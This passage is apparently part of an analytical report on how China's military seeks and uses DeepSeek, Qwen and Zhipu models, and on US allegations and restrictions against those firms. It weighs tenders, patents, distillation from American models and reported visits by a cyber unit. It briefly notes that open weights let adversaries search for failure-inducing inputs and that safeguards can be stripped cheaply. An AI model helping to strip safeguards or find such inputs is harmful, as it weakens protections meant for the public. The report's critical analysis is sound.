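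Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison looks strange because 48 hours would give the human team only about 17 seconds for each scenario. Even ten planners who divided the scenarios and never slept would have less than three minutes for each. Either the assessments were very shallow or the researchers did not time a real team. The system's speed, about 208 scenarios a second, suggests that an ordinary simulation made most of the assessments and the language model helped to set it up or summarise the results.

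The third system is publicly known only from a patent filing, which does not require a working product. Beihang University, which specialises in military aviation, is using DeepSeek to improve how a drone swarm makes decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning other drones and light aircraft.

Reuters said it could not establish whether all the products had been built. The same uncertainty applies to most of these sources, since tenders, patents and company brochures show what people hoped to buy, protect or sell rather than what was built. The hospital reports are better evidence of actual use than any of the material on combat systems, but they describe the tasks furthest from combat.

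### Requests in 2026

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee cited more recent notices in a November 2026 joint report. IANS described five of them, one of which predates R1.

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, open to local adaptation | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen |
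| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building agents, entirely offline | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computer systems. The July notice called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which goes well beyond the office work of early 2025. But the notice was for a training facility that the military wanted to buy, and the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

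The notices also suggest that DeepSeek's lead over other labs' models had narrowed. In 2025 Reuters found twelve tenders for DeepSeek and one for Qwen. By 2026 the medical project allowed either, and the May project called for four families of models. Five notices that American investigators chose to cite are a poor sample, but a buyer who will take either of two models does not depend on the company behind one. The PLA has a much greater stake in China having several good open models than in any particular lab.

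### Doubts inside the PLA

Military researchers have argued both for and against DeepSeek. Its supporters include experts at the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. NUDT researchers expect it to be most useful in electronic warfare, where it could combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a single picture. In one paper, they credit DeepSeek's design with cutting training energy by about 40% compared with models of GPT-4's class. Other researchers say it is an eighth the size of GPT-4, small enough for a drone.

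These comparisons deserve little weight. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so researchers at NUDT cannot have measured them. The full R1 also could not run on a drone; only a much smaller model derived from it would fit. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte processors can hold.

Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy made the same objection, that R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3 as more compact but found that it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. It is puzzling that they called V3 more compact, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two have the same number of parameters. Perhaps they meant that V3 gives shorter answers and so needs less computing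 for each one. The complaint about its advice is more serious and does not depend on the model's size.

Other defence institutes complained of delays of unpredictable length, results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts worried about the models' openness, because an enemy can download the same weights, study them and look for inputs that make the model fail. Supporters proposed safeguards such as watermarks and stricter login checks, but a watermark does not stop an enemy from studying a public model.

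The military's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, also insists that people must stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number that gave human commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while coverage of AI as a whole grew 2.6-fold. Lim cautions that an official newspaper reveals the institution's position, not what officers privately believe. Lim also argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he does not trust. If so, the doubts of a few artillery researchers may not slow adoption much.

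### Why use does not prove cooperation

A military unit or its contractor can run DeepSeek's open weights without telling the company, so DeepSeek might not know about a project until the press reports it.

This makes the tenders very weak evidence that DeepSeek itself is cooperating with the PLA. The PLA had good reason to ask for the best-known free Chinese model whether or not anyone at DeepSeek was willing to help. Even a hundred more tenders would show that the model is popular but barely change the odds that the company is involved.

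American companies are in the same position as the PLA here. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor made a commercial agreement with one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes an attack on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The use of its model does not by itself show that DeepSeek took part in the attack.

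Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of closed American models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In this method, called distillation, researchers put many questions to a strong model, collect its answers, and train a smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model then runs on their own computers, without further contact with the original.

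Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted a model that could explain military software, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore turned to distillation, first having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then using the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that monitors social media.

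Anthropic said that it does not provide commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations of its policies. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Nobody seriously suggests that either company meant to help the PLA, so military use of a model does not prove that its developer cooperated.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI would have strong legal and commercial reasons to refuse the PLA if it asked for help. DeepSeek's reasons would be much weaker, and refusing could be dangerous for Liang Wenfeng. The American cases show that military use of a model is poor evidence of its developer's cooperation, but they give no reason to think DeepSeek would refuse.

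Better evidence would be something the PLA could not get by downloading a file, such as an unreleased version of the model, a maintenance contract with DeepSeek, or a military paper co-written by DeepSeek engineers. Neither Reuters nor Cheung and Lau describe anything like this. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, but its silence is uninformative, since a Chinese company could hardly complain in public that China's army was using its product.

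### The allegation of willing support

In October 2025 a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. If that is true, DeepSeek belongs much higher on the scale of state influence than it would if military contractors had only downloaded its models without its help, because the company chose to provide support.

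In the remarks that Reuters quoted, the spokesperson named no contract, project or person. "Support" is also vague. It could mean engineers working on a weapons system, or handing over data about foreign users, which would help intelligence agencies without involving the military. DeepSeek did not respond.

Other American accusations are mostly about data. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and accused it of sending information about American users to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). It also accused the company of training on material taken unlawfully from American AI companies. In September 2026 three American security agencies expanded on this second accusation, writing that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions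 of tokens from American frontier models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Being aware of the extraction is not the same as directing it, and distillation by a commercial lab is not military work.

The State Department may know more than it can publish, since an intelligence agency would not reveal an intercepted message or a source inside the company to a reporter. But the department was also promoting American AI abroad, and in the same statement the spokesperson promised to keep the technology away from adversaries. A rival government's unsupported claim is a good reason to look for evidence of cooperation, but it isn't enough to conclude that cooperation exists.

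### The order against DeepSeek

A year later, the US government had to give formal reasons for acting against DeepSeek. On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying the company's products and requires them to remove any they already have. DHS had issued the order on 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also dates it to July.

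The order is based on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchases and covers DeepSeek's affiliates and third-party products built on its technology. Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days by showing, for example, that removal would interfere with critical work. That period, counted from July, ended on 22 September, before the public knew about the order. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out. The order also excludes national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in those run by intelligence agencies.

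DHS gave these reasons:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives security and intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems.
- Its services collect personal information and may track users.
- Officials or contractors could send sensitive information to China in their prompts.
- The models might contain malware or other weaknesses, and security researchers had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

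None of these risks involves help for the Chinese military. The order describes DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company", and most of the risks it lists are about the online service. An agency that ran the open weights on its own servers would not send prompts to China, but the model could still have hidden weaknesses. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over similar concerns about data.

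This omission counts somewhat against the State Department's allegation. Proof that DeepSeek willingly worked for the PLA would have considerably strengthened a legal order against it, and officials had a year to find some. The omission is not decisive, because the department also reviewed evidence that it did not publish, and the risk to government data was enough for its purpose. But the October order is not official confirmation of military ties.

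China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the order at once, going further than the foreign ministry, which had promised to protect Chinese companies. According to China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the measures discriminatory, said that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever they operate, and threatened "all necessary measures" if the companies suffered substantive harm. The spokesperson also asked both sides to use their dialogue on AI, but did not address military use, which DHS had not raised.

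### Zhipu's longer association with the state

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has been close to the state for longer than DeepSeek. It grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its investors include funds owned by Chinese city governments.

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025, a few days before DeepSeek released R1. Companies generally need a licence to send listed firms technology covered by American export rules. The department said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The PLA had requested GLM models three months before the listing, but that alone does not show that Zhipu helped the military.

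In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that four of Zhipu's co-founders had taken part in research partly funded by an institute, CGTRI. MI5, the British security service, says the institute has "very strong" ties to China's Ministry of State Security (EconoTimes, *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5*, 2026). MI5's public alert about the institute, issued on 30 September, did not mention Zhipu or the project.

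This is a weak link to the military because the Ministry of State Security is a civilian spy agency whose interests differ from the PLA's. Researchers also often know little about who is behind a grant. According to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert* (Stan, 2026), more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on CGTRI's projects, and presumably few of them thought they were working for Chinese intelligence. Zhipu's founders may have known more about the institute than foreigners did. The Chinese government rejected MI5's whole account as invented.

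### Visits from a cyber unit

In November 2026, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

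American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for judgements that are plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated. If the committees meant the same, they were not claiming proof. They did not say what the visitors discussed. The public annex on the subject is at most a page long. A classified annex may contain more, but outsiders cannot check it.

Repeated visits suggest some kind of relationship, since one visit could be a courtesy but several usually have a purpose. The bureau might have wanted help with GLM models it was already running, or a version adapted to its own work. It might also have been recruiting, or inspecting a company whose models could be used against Chinese networks. The purpose matters because a contract to adapt a model would count as work for the military, while an inspection would be closer to a restriction on the company. The phrase "associated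 with" also leaves open whether the visitors were serving officers, contractors or academics with a military connection.

Zhipu's technical strengths make the bureau's interest unsurprising. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws without human help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee says America's standards agency considered the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. This fits the idea that success attracts military attention, but the committees did not date the earlier visits, so it is unclear whether the visits began before or after Zhipu's models became this good.

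Because the weights are open, the bureau could download a published model without a visit. It could also remove the safeguards for what the committees estimate is a few thousand dollars of computing. If its people kept visiting anyway, they probably wanted something the download did not include, such as advice, staff or early access to the next model. This inference rests on the visits alone, but it is more reasonable than any that can be drawn from the tenders for DeepSeek.

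IANS did not quote a response from Zhipu about the reported visits. The company's only clear public position on military ties is therefore its rejection of the 2025 blacklisting, which predates the latest visit and so does not address the new claim.

### The committees' case for restrictions

The two Republican chairmen who announced the congressional report were also campaigning to extend federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Their announcement was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In the report's foreword, they compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment and write that the developers "answer to Beijing".

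Most of the report is about American companies that use Chinese models, and the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and official advisories, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Military links strengthen the argument for restrictions, so the committees had a reason to include every link they could find and present it as strongly as possible. It is therefore more credible that they claimed only moderate confidence about Zhipu and kept the visits separate from the procurement notices instead of treating the notices as proof of contact.

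The public annex describes a contact involving Zhipu but makes no similar claim about DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek was the better-known target and one of the two committees had been investigating it since at least early 2025.

| | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Origins and money | Hedge fund; small state-linked stakes since 2026 | University research group; state investors |
| Military requests for its models | Dozens in 2025, more in 2026 | At least one, in October 2024 |
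| American accusation of military help | State Department, 2025, without published evidence | Commerce Department, 2025; House committees, 2026 |
| Reported contact with a military unit | None in these accounts | Several visits, purpose unknown |
| Company's reply | None to Reuters in 2025 | Denied the basis for the 2025 listing; none quoted on the visits |

The PLA requests DeepSeek's models most often, but the evidence of military contact is strongest for Zhipu. Popularity with military buyers depends mainly on a model being good, free and well known, while Zhipu's contacts may owe as much to its location, university connections and particular skill at cyber work as to these qualities. Even for Zhipu, the committees reported only who entered the building, not whether anyone inside agreed to do anything for the visitors.
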